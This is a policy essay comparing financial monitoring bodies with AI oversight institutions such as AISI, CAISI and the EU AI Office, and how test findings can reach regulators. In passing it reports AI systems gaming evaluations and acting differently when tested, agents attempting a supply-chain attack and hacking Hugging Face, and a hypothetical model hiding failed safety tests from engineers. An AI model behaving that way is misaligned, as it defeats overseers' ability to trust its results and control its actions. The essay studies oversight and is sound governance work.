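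Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reported that the office had 196 employees when Trump's second term began and about 100 in March 2026, when the Treasury announced further layoffs. Only a few people remained on the data team. In 2025, House Republicans had tried to all but eliminate the office through a budget bill, arguing that it duplicated work the Council could do itself, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the bill could not include the provision. Regulators have their own research teams, but none had closed the gap in the repo data. Former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen signed a letter defending the office.

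The office's weak point was its dependence on the Treasury. The director sets its budget and staff numbers "in consultation with" the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the Council and sets the fees with the Council's approval. The fees therefore protected the office from Congress but not from the Treasury. The cuts did not reduce the federal deficit, because the fees came from banks. The director's six-year term also gave little protection. The last director confirmed by the Senate left in 2022, and by March 2026 Lincoln Foran, who had only recently joined the office, was in charge. In a passage quoted by GARP, an association of risk professionals, the office wrote that it had reduced its workforce "to align with the administration's goals".

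During the first round of cuts, Greg Feldberg, a former senior official at the office, had written in Brookings' *Don’t dismantle the post-crisis early warning system* that the office had to say unpopular things and needed more independence to do so. Regulators disliked its analysis of their own fields, and an SEC staff member called its study of asset managers an "act of war against the SEC" in a memoir. Agreements to share data with the office took months or years. Feldberg listed proposals to move the office out of the Treasury, to New York or to the Commerce Department.

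The office still works. Dealers must send it their files every day, and its staff published the analysis of clearing in August 2026. It reported answering all of the Council's requests on time in 2025. But that measure would stay at 100 percent even if the office stopped looking for dangers the Council had not asked about, which is the work a shrinking staff would probably give up first.

### Europe's duty to act or explain

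The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which an EU regulation created in 2010, gets most of its information from other public bodies. It cannot subpoena banks. It asks the EU's financial supervisory authorities for data, normally in summary form, and must give reasons if it requests data that identifies individual firms. The heads of the national central banks hold most of the votes on its board, and the President of the European Central Bank chairs it.

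When the board sees a danger to the financial system, it can issue a warning, which describes the danger, or a recommendation, which also sets out a remedy and a deadline. It can address these to the EU, member states, or European and national authorities, but not to banks. The board needs two-thirds of the votes to adopt a recommendation, and the same share to publish either a warning or a recommendation.

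Article 17 of Regulation 1092/2010 requires whoever receives an ESRB recommendation to report what they have done about it or justify doing nothing, a rule known as "act or explain". The ESRB then grades each reply.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | The recipient did everything the recommendation asked |
| Largely compliant | Only negligible parts are missing |
| Partially compliant | The most important parts are in place, with some deficiencies |
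| Materially non-compliant | The recipient did something, but significant deficiencies remain |
| Non-compliant | The recipient did almost nothing that the recommendation asked |
| Sufficiently explained | The recipient did not act, but gave good reasons |
| Insufficiently explained | The recipient did not act, and its reasons were inadequate |

A recipient can therefore decline to follow an ESRB recommendation if it gives adequate reasons. If the ESRB finds the reasons inadequate, it informs the recipient, the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the relevant supervisory authorities, but it cannot impose a fine.

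One of the ESRB's first recommendations, in December 2011, shows both the strength and the limits of the procedure. It called on every member state to name, in law, an authority responsible for protecting the financial system as a whole. Separate parts covered the authority's objective, structure, powers, openness and independence. Governments had to report progress by mid-2012 and finish a year later. The ESRB assessed each country against each part, combined the results into an overall grade and published its assessment in June 2014.

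Most countries had named an authority by then. Italy did not create its committee for this purpose until December 2023, more than ten years after the deadline, so a poor grade evidently did not force a large government to hurry. The Bank of Italy already controlled several of the relevant tools for banks, which made the delay less important.

The ESRB can also follow up on its earlier warnings. In 2016 it warned Austria about risks in its housing market. Austrian authorities issued non-binding guidance on prudent mortgage lending in 2018. In December 2021 the ESRB recommended binding limits, which Austria introduced in August 2022. Austria's own central bank had also been worried about mortgages, so the limits were not solely due to the ESRB, but its recommendation meant that the government had to either act or give reasons for not acting.

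### Where advice becomes an order

Under the Bank of England Act 1998, as amended in 2012, Britain's FPC can make recommendations to almost anyone. If it makes a recommendation to the PRA or the FCA on a "comply or explain" basis, the regulator must follow it as soon as reasonably practicable or give its reasons for refusing. The committee can also give either regulator a direction, which it must obey.

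In June 2014 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income make up no more than 15 percent of a lender's new mortgages. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) turned this into a rule for lenders, but it could legally have declined if it explained why. A year later the FPC directed the PRA to require major banks to fund a minimum share of their assets with their own capital. The PRA could influence how to implement this direction but could not refuse it.

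Parliament limited this power in three ways. The Treasury has to specify each kind of measure in an order, normally with Parliament's approval in advance. The FPC's directions can cover a class of firms, such as mortgage lenders, but not one named bank. And the FPC gives its directions to the regulator, which then makes the rule that binds the firms.

| | Office of Financial Research | ESRB | FPC |
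|---|---|---|---|
| Can it make firms provide data? | Yes | No, it asks other authorities | Not itself; the PRA and FCA can |
| Must regulators answer its recommendations? | No, though they must answer some made by the Council | Yes | The PRA and FCA must, if it asks them to comply or explain |
| Can it give a regulator orders? | No | No | Yes, with tools approved in advance |
| Can it give orders to a single firm? | No | No | No |

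The FPC is less separate from the regulators than this table suggests. The heads of the PRA and the FCA both sit on the committee, so they help write the instructions they receive. This makes them unlikely to refuse and probably improves the instructions. But when the committee next assesses the mortgage market, it will partly be assessing its own limit on mortgages. The ESRB and the American office have fewer such decisions to defend.

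### What AI monitoring could borrow

In *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman called for "technoprudential" policy, by analogy with the policies that protect the financial system as a whole. They also proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The analogy is useful for coordination between countries, but the Financial Stability Board can rely on national regulators who already collect data from banks, while few governments collect comparable data from AI developers. Stein and colleagues' comparison with Britain's statistics office, which can make businesses answer its surveys, deals with the earlier step of collecting data nationally.

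Several of the legal devices would transfer easily to AI monitoring. A law could let AISI or CAISI demand a developer's test results or internal logs after a written finding that it needed them, and leave a court to punish refusal. The head of the monitoring body could testify to lawmakers without clearing the testimony first. The American experience suggests that the law should also set a minimum budget and give no minister influence over the number of staff.

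The act-or-explain requirement would be harder to copy, because it needs a recipient that can act. A British recommendation about medical software could go to the MHRA. A recommendation about a developer's internal use of its models could only go to ministers, because no British regulator has power over that use. In the EU, recommendations would go to the AI Office, which could be required to explain why it had closed a warning from its scientific panel.

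The biggest difference is in the data. Both sides of a repo need a record of who owes what, so the information existed before any official asked for it. A dollar borrowed from one dealer is the same as a dollar borrowed from another. Over three million companies and funds have a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code that lets officials recognise the same borrower in different dealers' files.

AI developers keep no comparable set of records. Two companies could report the same success rate in a cyber test and mean different things, because one gave its model more attempts or better tools. There is also no settled way to count internal use or incidents. Training compute comes closest to a common unit, though it has faults.

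An AI monitoring body would therefore need the power to set data formats at least as much as the power to subpoena. It could begin with a few items, such as the compute used in each large training run, the number of agents with access to a company's own systems, and results from one shared test run under fixed conditions. A pilot would show which of these are informative. Feldberg recalled that governments took decades to produce reliable figures for national output. Even in the repo market, where contracts were fairly standard, regulators waited nine years for complete data, and an AI monitoring body could not wait that long.

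Publishing the results would also be harder. The American office can publish a total for some 40 firms without revealing any single dealer's figure. There are only five or six leading AI developers, so each could subtract its own figure from a published total and make a good guess at its rivals' figures.

Routine data would be most useful where a danger is spread across companies, as it was with Long-Term Capital Management. Someone planning a cyberattack might divide the work among three developers' models, so that each company saw only a harmless part. A central body with records from all three might notice the pattern, but it would need some information about individual users, which raises privacy questions that repo data do not. If a model deceived its developer during internal use, a subpoena for the logs would reveal more than a daily file.

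## How findings can reach regulators without the monitoring body gaining their powers

Most of the bodies described so far have only some of the five powers of oversight. The table lists each body's powers in its own field, so the entry for the PRA and FCA covers their powers over financial firms, not AI developers.

| Body | What it can observe | Information power | Publishing and advising | Rule-making | Enforcement |
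|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Models that developers share | No | Yes | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | Models that developers share | No | Yes, though it had stopped publishing by November 2026 | No | No |
| AI Office (EU) | Models on the EU market | Yes | Yes | Only details that the AI Act leaves to the Commission | Yes, including recalls |
| Scientific panel (EU) | Public evidence, and what the Commission obtains for it | No | Formal alerts to the AI Office | No | No |
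| Cal OES (California) | Reports that developers must send | Nothing beyond those reports | Anonymised annual report | Almost none | No |
| Department of Financial Services office (New York) | Reports that developers must send | Can add reporting duties | Annual report from 2028 | On reporting | Small fines over registration |
| PRA and FCA (UK) | Firms they supervise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NASA's reporting system (US) | Reports that crews volunteer | No | Alerts and a newsletter | No | No |
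| NTSB (US) | Accidents | Yes | Public recommendations | No | No |
| Food Safety Authority (EU) | Studies that companies submit for approval | Only through the approval process | Published opinions | No | No |
| UN panel on AI | Published research | No | Reports and briefs | No | No |
| Office of Financial Research (US) | Financial companies' data | Yes | Yes | On data only | No, courts enforce its subpoenas |
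| ESRB (EU) | Other authorities' data | Only over other authorities | Warnings and recommendations | No | No |
| FPC (UK) | Data from the PRA and FCA | Not itself | Recommendations | Can direct the PRA and FCA to make certain rules | No |

The NTSB and the Office of Financial Research can compel evidence but cannot tell a company how to behave. Among the AI bodies, only New York's office comes close to this combination. Britain could therefore give AISI a right of access without making it a regulator.

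### Testing the case for separation

Supporters of separation say that companies tell more to a body that cannot punish them. The Tony Blair Institute opposes making AISI a regulator because it thinks the change would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. The best evidence comes from aviation, where pilots distrusted the FAA's promise of leniency in 1975 and have since sent NASA more than two million reports. But NASA's system also brought them limited immunity, so we can't tell how many would have reported to NASA without that protection.

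The evidence from AI is mixed on whether developers cooperate more with a body that cannot punish them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. Companies try to fix such flaws and report back to AISI. They might cooperate less if each successful trick could become evidence against them. Yet Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI even though AISI had no power to fine the company, so lacking that power does not guarantee access.

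The argument also assumes that what a company discloses will stay with the monitoring body. But CAISI shares a department with officials who can restrict models, and Cal OES can pass incident reports to the Attorney General. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) add in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that disclosure can expose a developer to legal liability, and that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously at all. They suggest combining penalties for misreporting with a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability arising from their reports. Restricting how disclosures can be used, or providing a safe harbour, probably encourages candour more than creating a separate office whose files a regulator can read.

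Separation is also supposed to make assessments more credible. The NTSB could blame the FAA's oversight for the Alaska Airlines accident because it had no part in that oversight. But separating an assessor from the regulator doesn't make it less dependent on the companies. The Food Safety Authority also had no part in the votes on glyphosate, yet it relied on manufacturers' studies, just as AISI relies on developers for access to their models.

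The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has its own conduct to defend, because some of the unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 2026 happened during its tests. In October it published its analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. AISI deserves credit for publishing, but it was investigating its own accident, and Congress tried to prevent that kind of self-investigation in aviation.

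Even a fully independent tester may be wrong. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares AI testing with nuclear inspection. Inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but AI testers can show only that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one. Some models also recognise tests and change their behaviour, and AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Better testing methods may therefore improve credibility more than reorganising institutions would.

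The third argument is that sector regulators know their fields. The Bank of England, for example, turned AISI's results into advice about patching and recovery, and by early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, 76 percent of them in radiology. The FDA also lets a manufacturer agree in advance which changes to a device will not need new approval. Rost rated it the most accountable of six arrangements, although these ratings are one analyst's judgements. However, the FDA had authorised no generative AI devices, so its experience may be less useful for products built on general-purpose models.

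This argument supports leaving decisions about hospitals to health regulators, but it does not show that monitoring and regulation need separate institutions. The FDA monitors and regulates devices, and Rost thinks it does both fairly well. Separation is more useful for general-purpose models, because no sector regulator can easily test a model on behalf of all the others.

### Testing the case against it

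The first objection is that developers can withdraw voluntary access, as the events of autumn 2026 proved. Rost adds that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to share a model. A short law could require AISI to publish every refusal. This would cost little, though a developer might avoid the publicity by offering very limited access. In August the minister for AI defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

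But a monitoring body can be separate from the regulator and still compel access, as the NTSB does with subpoenas. The objection therefore supports giving AISI the power to demand information, but not the power to regulate conduct. Even a merged body like the AI Office may be unable to demand a model that its developer does not offer in Europe.

A harder objection is that regulators can ignore a monitoring body's findings. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that if AISI found a serious risk, it could advise the developer but not make it act. According to MLex, the Ada Lovelace Institute complained in July that AISI's testing was disconnected from regulatory action. The NTSB's long wait for cockpit receivers shows how damaging this can be, even where the regulator has a duty to respond.

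Merging the bodies would shorten the route from a finding to a decision but not guarantee a good decision. The FAA knew about the dangerous approach to Dulles before the 1974 crash. The AI Office can close an alert from its scientific panel without explaining why. In a merged body, outsiders may never learn that a manager rejected a tester's warning. Separation at least creates a record of the disagreement, if the monitoring body can publish.

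Separation can also split scarce expertise, and few public bodies can hire enough people who understand frontier models. The Red Book committee thought assessors worked best when they knew which measures a regulator was considering. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns of a similar problem between countries, where companies could face overlapping tests under conflicting standards.

The British banking case weakens this objection. The Bank of England used AISI's results alongside its own knowledge of banks instead of building its own version of AISI. A central monitoring body can serve many regulators with one team of testers. Each regulator still needs a few people who can question the results, and the MHRA may struggle to find even those. But merging monitoring with regulation would not create more experts, and the AI Office already has to divide its staff between the two.

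Finally, some risks arise inside a developer before anyone has built a product. The clearest example is the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which no bank or hospital regulator could have prevented. A plan therefore cannot rely on sector regulators alone. This does not mean the testers should have the power to act on these risks, because a legislature could give that power to another body.

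### Seven channels

A finding can travel by several routes, and a monitoring body would normally use more than one.

| Channel | What it needs in law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | Permission to use developers' confidential material, and exemptions from freedom-of-information requests for the rest | Testers must leave out details that would help attackers |
| Confidential briefing | The developer's consent or a legal exception to confidentiality | Outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator acted |
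| Legal gateway | A statute that names the recipients and permitted uses | Developers may disclose less if the permitted uses include punishment |
| Secondment | An agreement on who directs the employee, with rules on secrecy and conflicts of interest | The knowledge may leave when the employee does |
| Joint testing | The developer's consent, or an information power that covers both bodies | The regulator may need staff and secure equipment |
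| Formal referral | A statutory power to refer a finding, and a recipient with the power to deal with it | The recipient may do nothing |
| Duty to respond | A statute that sets a deadline and requires reasons | The recipient can give reasons and still do nothing |

A legal gateway is a provision that lets one public body give another information that it would otherwise have to keep secret. In Britain, for example, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 generally forbids the PRA and FCA to disclose firms' confidential information without consent, but section 349 lets the Treasury make exceptions. AISI has no statute of its own, so what it can share presumably depends largely on its agreements with developers. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets unless the law authorises it.

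A gateway for AI could specify who receives findings and how they may use them. It might allow the MHRA to use a developer's test results to warn hospitals or start its own inquiry, but not as evidence for fining the developer. The MHRA could still fine a device maker on evidence it gathered itself. Kolt and colleagues also propose giving different information to different recipients. Governments would see details of a model's design and training, while other developers would see only risks and remedies, and only if they shared their own.

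An earlier British proposal combined several of these channels. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone, 2023) suggested that developers voluntarily report to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, ideally at least a month before training a model and again a month before deploying it. The reports would cover computing power and evaluation results. A policy manager and two experts, possibly on secondment, would analyse them and send recommendations to regulators, standards bodies and security advisers.

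Mulani and Whittlestone wanted officials and developers to agree on a protocol for who could see each piece of information and how they could use it. Their model was the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that cybersecurity agencies use to show how widely a recipient may share information. Such a protocol would be quick to introduce because it would need no new law. But labels would give a developer little protection if a court ordered disclosure, and Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that developers might also need assurances about liability.

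A monitoring body could also test models jointly with a regulator. AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024, but both were monitoring bodies. A health regulator could send a clinician to help AISI choose realistic questions about drug doses. The regulator would then understand the test's limits before it had to act on the results, and AISI would be more likely to measure what doctors need to know.

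A formal referral records which regulator received a finding and when. British competition law pairs such referrals with a duty to respond. Under section 11 of the Enterprise Act 2002, certain consumer organisations can send a "super-complaint" to the Competition and Markets Authority, which must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. Parliament could give AISI a similar right to refer findings to sector regulators. Ninety days would be too long for a dangerous model, so regulators would need to answer urgent findings within days, even if only to say what they would do while they investigated.

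### How an adviser becomes a regulator

A monitoring body can acquire power without any change to its own legal position, for example when a rule cites its tests. If a health regulator allows hospitals to use only models that have passed an AISI evaluation, the pass mark AISI chooses becomes a condition for selling to hospitals. California's duty to list substances that IARC classifies as causing cancer had a similar effect.

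Buyers can also turn advice into a requirement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for the British firms that evaluate AI for critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation service would certify the firms that met them, and certification would also help those firms win private contracts. They accept that this would go beyond AISI's present role and need a political decision. If electricity companies bought only models that a certified firm had approved, AISI's requirements would indirectly determine what developers had to do to sell to them.

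A monitoring body can also gain a regulator's power in practice if ministers always follow its advice. Burnham adopted much of the warning from de Zoete and Burnikell within a day, but one letter does not make AISI a regulator. If a future minister had the power to block releases, however, and blocked exactly the models that AISI called dangerous, developers would treat AISI's judgement as the real decision, although only the minister's decision could be challenged in court as an exercise of that power.

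Credit ratings are the best-documented example of regulators using findings from bodies that have no regulatory powers. Agencies such as Moody's assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1936 American bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC let brokers hold less capital against bonds with high ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies, which at first meant Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Other regulators then used the same category of agencies in rules for banks and investment funds.

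A low rating could now legally prevent some investors from buying a bond. The rating agencies had no power over the companies they rated, and argued that their ratings were only opinions, protected by the constitution as free speech. The law professor Frank Partnoy called what they sold "regulatory licenses", because a good rating was valuable to a bond issuer even if it gave investors no new information. Issuers also paid for the ratings. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash of 2008, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it.

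Congress responded in section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Federal agencies had a year to review their rules, and then had to replace references to credit ratings with their own standards of creditworthiness. The SEC did not change its main rule for money market funds until 2015, and did not remove ratings from another rule until 2023. Bank regulators told banks to judge for themselves whether a borrower could meet its commitments, which was easier for large banks than for small ones. Many investors kept using ratings by choice, as did state insurance regulators, whom section 939A did not bind.

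AISI differs from Moody's because developers do not pay it for a favourable result. The comparison still shows how rules can, one at a time, turn a useful measurement into a legal test that companies must pass, and how hard this is to undo once companies and regulators have organised their work around it.

### Safeguards and their costs

Regulators could write rules that state what property a product must have, without naming the monitoring body's test. A health regulator might require a manufacturer to show that its product gives safe drug doses, and accept an AISI result as one kind of evidence. The regulator would then need staff to judge other evidence, and small manufacturers would be less certain what evidence was enough.

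Recognising several evaluators would prevent one body from controlling access to a market. But companies might then choose the most lenient evaluator, as bond issuers could choose among rating agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would prevent this, but it would require another institution and more fees.

A monitoring body that publishes success rates instead of a "pass" or "fail" makes it harder for a regulator to copy the result straight into a rule. But a hospital manager may not know how to use the result, so somebody else has to explain it.

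Ministers and regulators should give their own reasons for decisions, including any costs and benefits the testers did not consider. A legislature could also make every rule that cites a specific test expire after, say, three years unless the regulator renews it. Renewal would take time and create some uncertainty for companies, but AI tests become outdated much faster than bond ratings. Without an expiry date, a rule could keep relying on a test long after every new model could pass it.

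### An invented test result

This example and its figures are invented. A monitoring body tests whether models can break into a widely used but outdated computer system without human help. Last year's best model succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts (5 percent), and a new model succeeds in 27 of 60 (45 percent). Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly 2 to 14 percent for the old model and 33 to 58 percent for the new one, do not overlap.

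The monitoring body sends the results to the banking, health and energy regulators, each of which must respond within 30 days. Nobody defended the test system, so each regulator adjusts the success rate for the defences in its sector. The banking regulator estimates that real attacks would succeed a tenth as often as in the test, the health regulator half as often, and the energy regulator a fifth as often. Each then multiplies its adjusted rate by the number of serious attempts it expects in a year and the average loss from a successful attack.

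| | Banking | Health | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Success rate with the old model | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Success rate with the new model | 4.5% | 22.5% | 9% |
| Loss per successful attack | £10 million | £4 million | £500 million |
| Expected yearly loss with the old model | £1 million | £2 million | £10 million |
| Expected yearly loss with the new model | £9 million | £18 million | £90 million |

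The banking regulator requires faster patching, which costs £4 million a year and halves the expected loss, preventing £4.5 million in losses, only slightly more than the cost. The health regulator rejects a proposal to replace every outdated system, because it would cost £60 million a year to prevent losses of £18 million. It instead tells hospitals to disconnect the most exposed machines, which costs £5 million and halves the loss. The energy regulator orders operators to isolate their control systems within two weeks, which costs £15 million a year and prevents 90 percent of the expected loss, or £81 million.

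All three regulators used the same test result, and their different answers are reasonable. The monitoring body could not have worked out those answers, because it did not know how well hospitals detect intruders or how much damage a power cut would do. If it had recommended replacing the outdated system everywhere, its advice would have been wrong for hospitals.

Uncertainty in the test also matters more to the banking regulator than to the others. At the bottom of the new model's range, 33 percent, the expected loss in banking would be £6.6 million, and faster patching would save only £3.3 million but cost £4 million. The health and energy regulators' measures would still be worthwhile. If the monitoring body had reported only a "fail", the banking regulator would not have known this. With the range, it might sensibly ask for more test attempts before making an expensive rule.

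Across the three sectors, the expected loss rises from £13 million to £117 million. Suppose the developer could halve the model's success rate by spending £20 million a year on better safeguards. If no regulator had yet acted, this would prevent losses of £58.5 million. But no single sector regulator would see the whole benefit, and none could order the developer to do it. The monitoring body should therefore also send the finding to someone responsible for the model itself.

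### A finding that belongs to no sector

Suppose that AISI, with a developer's permission, examines a model that the company uses only internally, to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. AISI's testers discover that the model has been hiding failed safety tests from the engineers. There is no product to recall or customer to warn, but the next model may inherit the problem.

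Kolt and colleagues list four things that a government body needs if it is to receive such information, and none of the obvious candidates has all four. The body must be able to keep the information secure, have the technical skill to understand it, have the resources and legal authority to act, and be independent enough to act impartially.

| Possible owner | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
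| A minister | Can involve the whole government quickly | Has no general power over frontier developers in Britain, and may also want their investment |
| The monitoring body | Already understands the evidence | Would judge a case that rests on its own findings, and might lose developers' cooperation |
| An existing department or regulator | Already has legal powers and staff | Has those powers for another purpose, such as controlling exports |
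| A regulator for frontier models | Could have powers designed for internal deployment | Would need scarce experts and a new law |
| An independent investigator | Could compel evidence without deciding on punishment | Could not order a remedy, and might have to wait for an incident |

Some American legislators want developers to report to an existing department. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes a bill that would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set thresholds for which models and developers are covered. Those developers would have seven days to report certain events, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight and the "autonomous acceleration" of AI development. The bill would therefore cover the hidden test results, even if no physical harm had occurred. But it would not be enough to require reports without settling who must act on them, and these reports would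 go to the department that restricted Anthropic's models in June.

The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to a regulator for frontier models, but it is unclear whether it has authority over models that developers use only internally. In Britain, the finding could go only to a minister, who could ask the developer to stop using the model and make a refusal public, but could not order the developer to stop.

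A regulator for frontier models seems the best long-term holder of enforcement powers, because it could build up expertise and courts could review its orders. AISI could keep running the tests and refer its findings to the regulator, which would decide whether to require better containment or suspend internal use. The regulator would also need its own power to demand logs.

Until such a regulator exists, Parliament could require a named minister to receive any finding that no sector regulator accepts and to respond within days. This would prevent regulators from passing the finding to one another while the developer continued to train the next model, though it would not ensure that the minister's decision was wise or impartial.

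### Independence from government

A monitoring body that is independent of regulators can still depend heavily on ministers, who may change its budget or decide which risks it studies. Rost notes that when AISI replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, issues such as bias and discrimination fell outside its scope. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says even private evaluators have begun to work more closely with national security bodies. A health regulator worried about unequal treatment of patients may therefore find that nobody has tested for it.

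Given the decline of the Office of Financial Research, a statute for a monitoring body would have to protect its budget and staff as well as its head. That protection would also make the body harder to reform if it performed poorly.

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), Scott Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, proposes placing the monitoring body outside government. He argues that government bodies are politically fragile and that universities can close research centres that do not fit their structures, as Oxford did in 2024 with the Future of Humanity Institute, an influential centre for research on AI and other large-scale risks.

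Wallsten's institute would have about 14 resident scholars and spend roughly $12 million a year. AI companies could provide a $250 million endowment through an irrevocable trust, but donors would have no board seats or veto. Trustees would serve staggered terms, and the institute would publish its conflict-of-interest rules. Wallsten would also locate it away from political capitals to reduce officials' influence.

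The budget would be 4.8 percent of the endowment each year, so the investments would have to earn about that much above inflation for the endowment to keep its value. This is possible, but a long period of poor returns would force the institute to shrink or ask for more money. Wallsten also recognises that founders shape an institution before its protections take effect. Companies that cannot control the research later might still influence the choice of the first trustees.

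The institute would have no access to proprietary models or training data. Wallsten wants it to study actors, incentives and institutions, just as the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed ideas about nuclear deterrence without building bombs. It would assess each year whether companies' safety frameworks constrain them, model competition between developers, and prepare scenarios for regulators. The institute would not depend on developers' goodwill, because it would have no access for them to withdraw.

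It also means the institute could not replace AISI. The institute's scholars would not have discovered the jump from 5 to 45 percent in the invented cyber test, or the model that hid failed safety tests. Wallsten also wants the institute to analyse incidents after they happen and says this would not require model weights or training data. That may be true of many governance failures, but explaining why an agent deceived its developer would probably require the developer's logs. CEPA points out that government testers can also use national security information that even the leading developers lack.

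Wallsten considers several objections to the proposal: existing institutions might do the work if they had more money, several smaller institutes might be better than one, and the problem might be too poorly defined for any institute to solve. Wallsten replies that $12 million a year is a small price for finding out. This is persuasive if officials use the institute's work. Wallsten says the founders should revise or abandon the institute if it has not demonstrably influenced any decision after five years.

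The institute would be well placed to check whether the channels between monitoring bodies and regulators work. It could compare AISI's published findings with what regulators did about them, and report which findings regulators never answered. It would need referrals and responses to be public, but it would not need access to a frontier model. It could also criticise AISI, CAISI and the developers without fear of losing a government grant or an invitation to test the next release.
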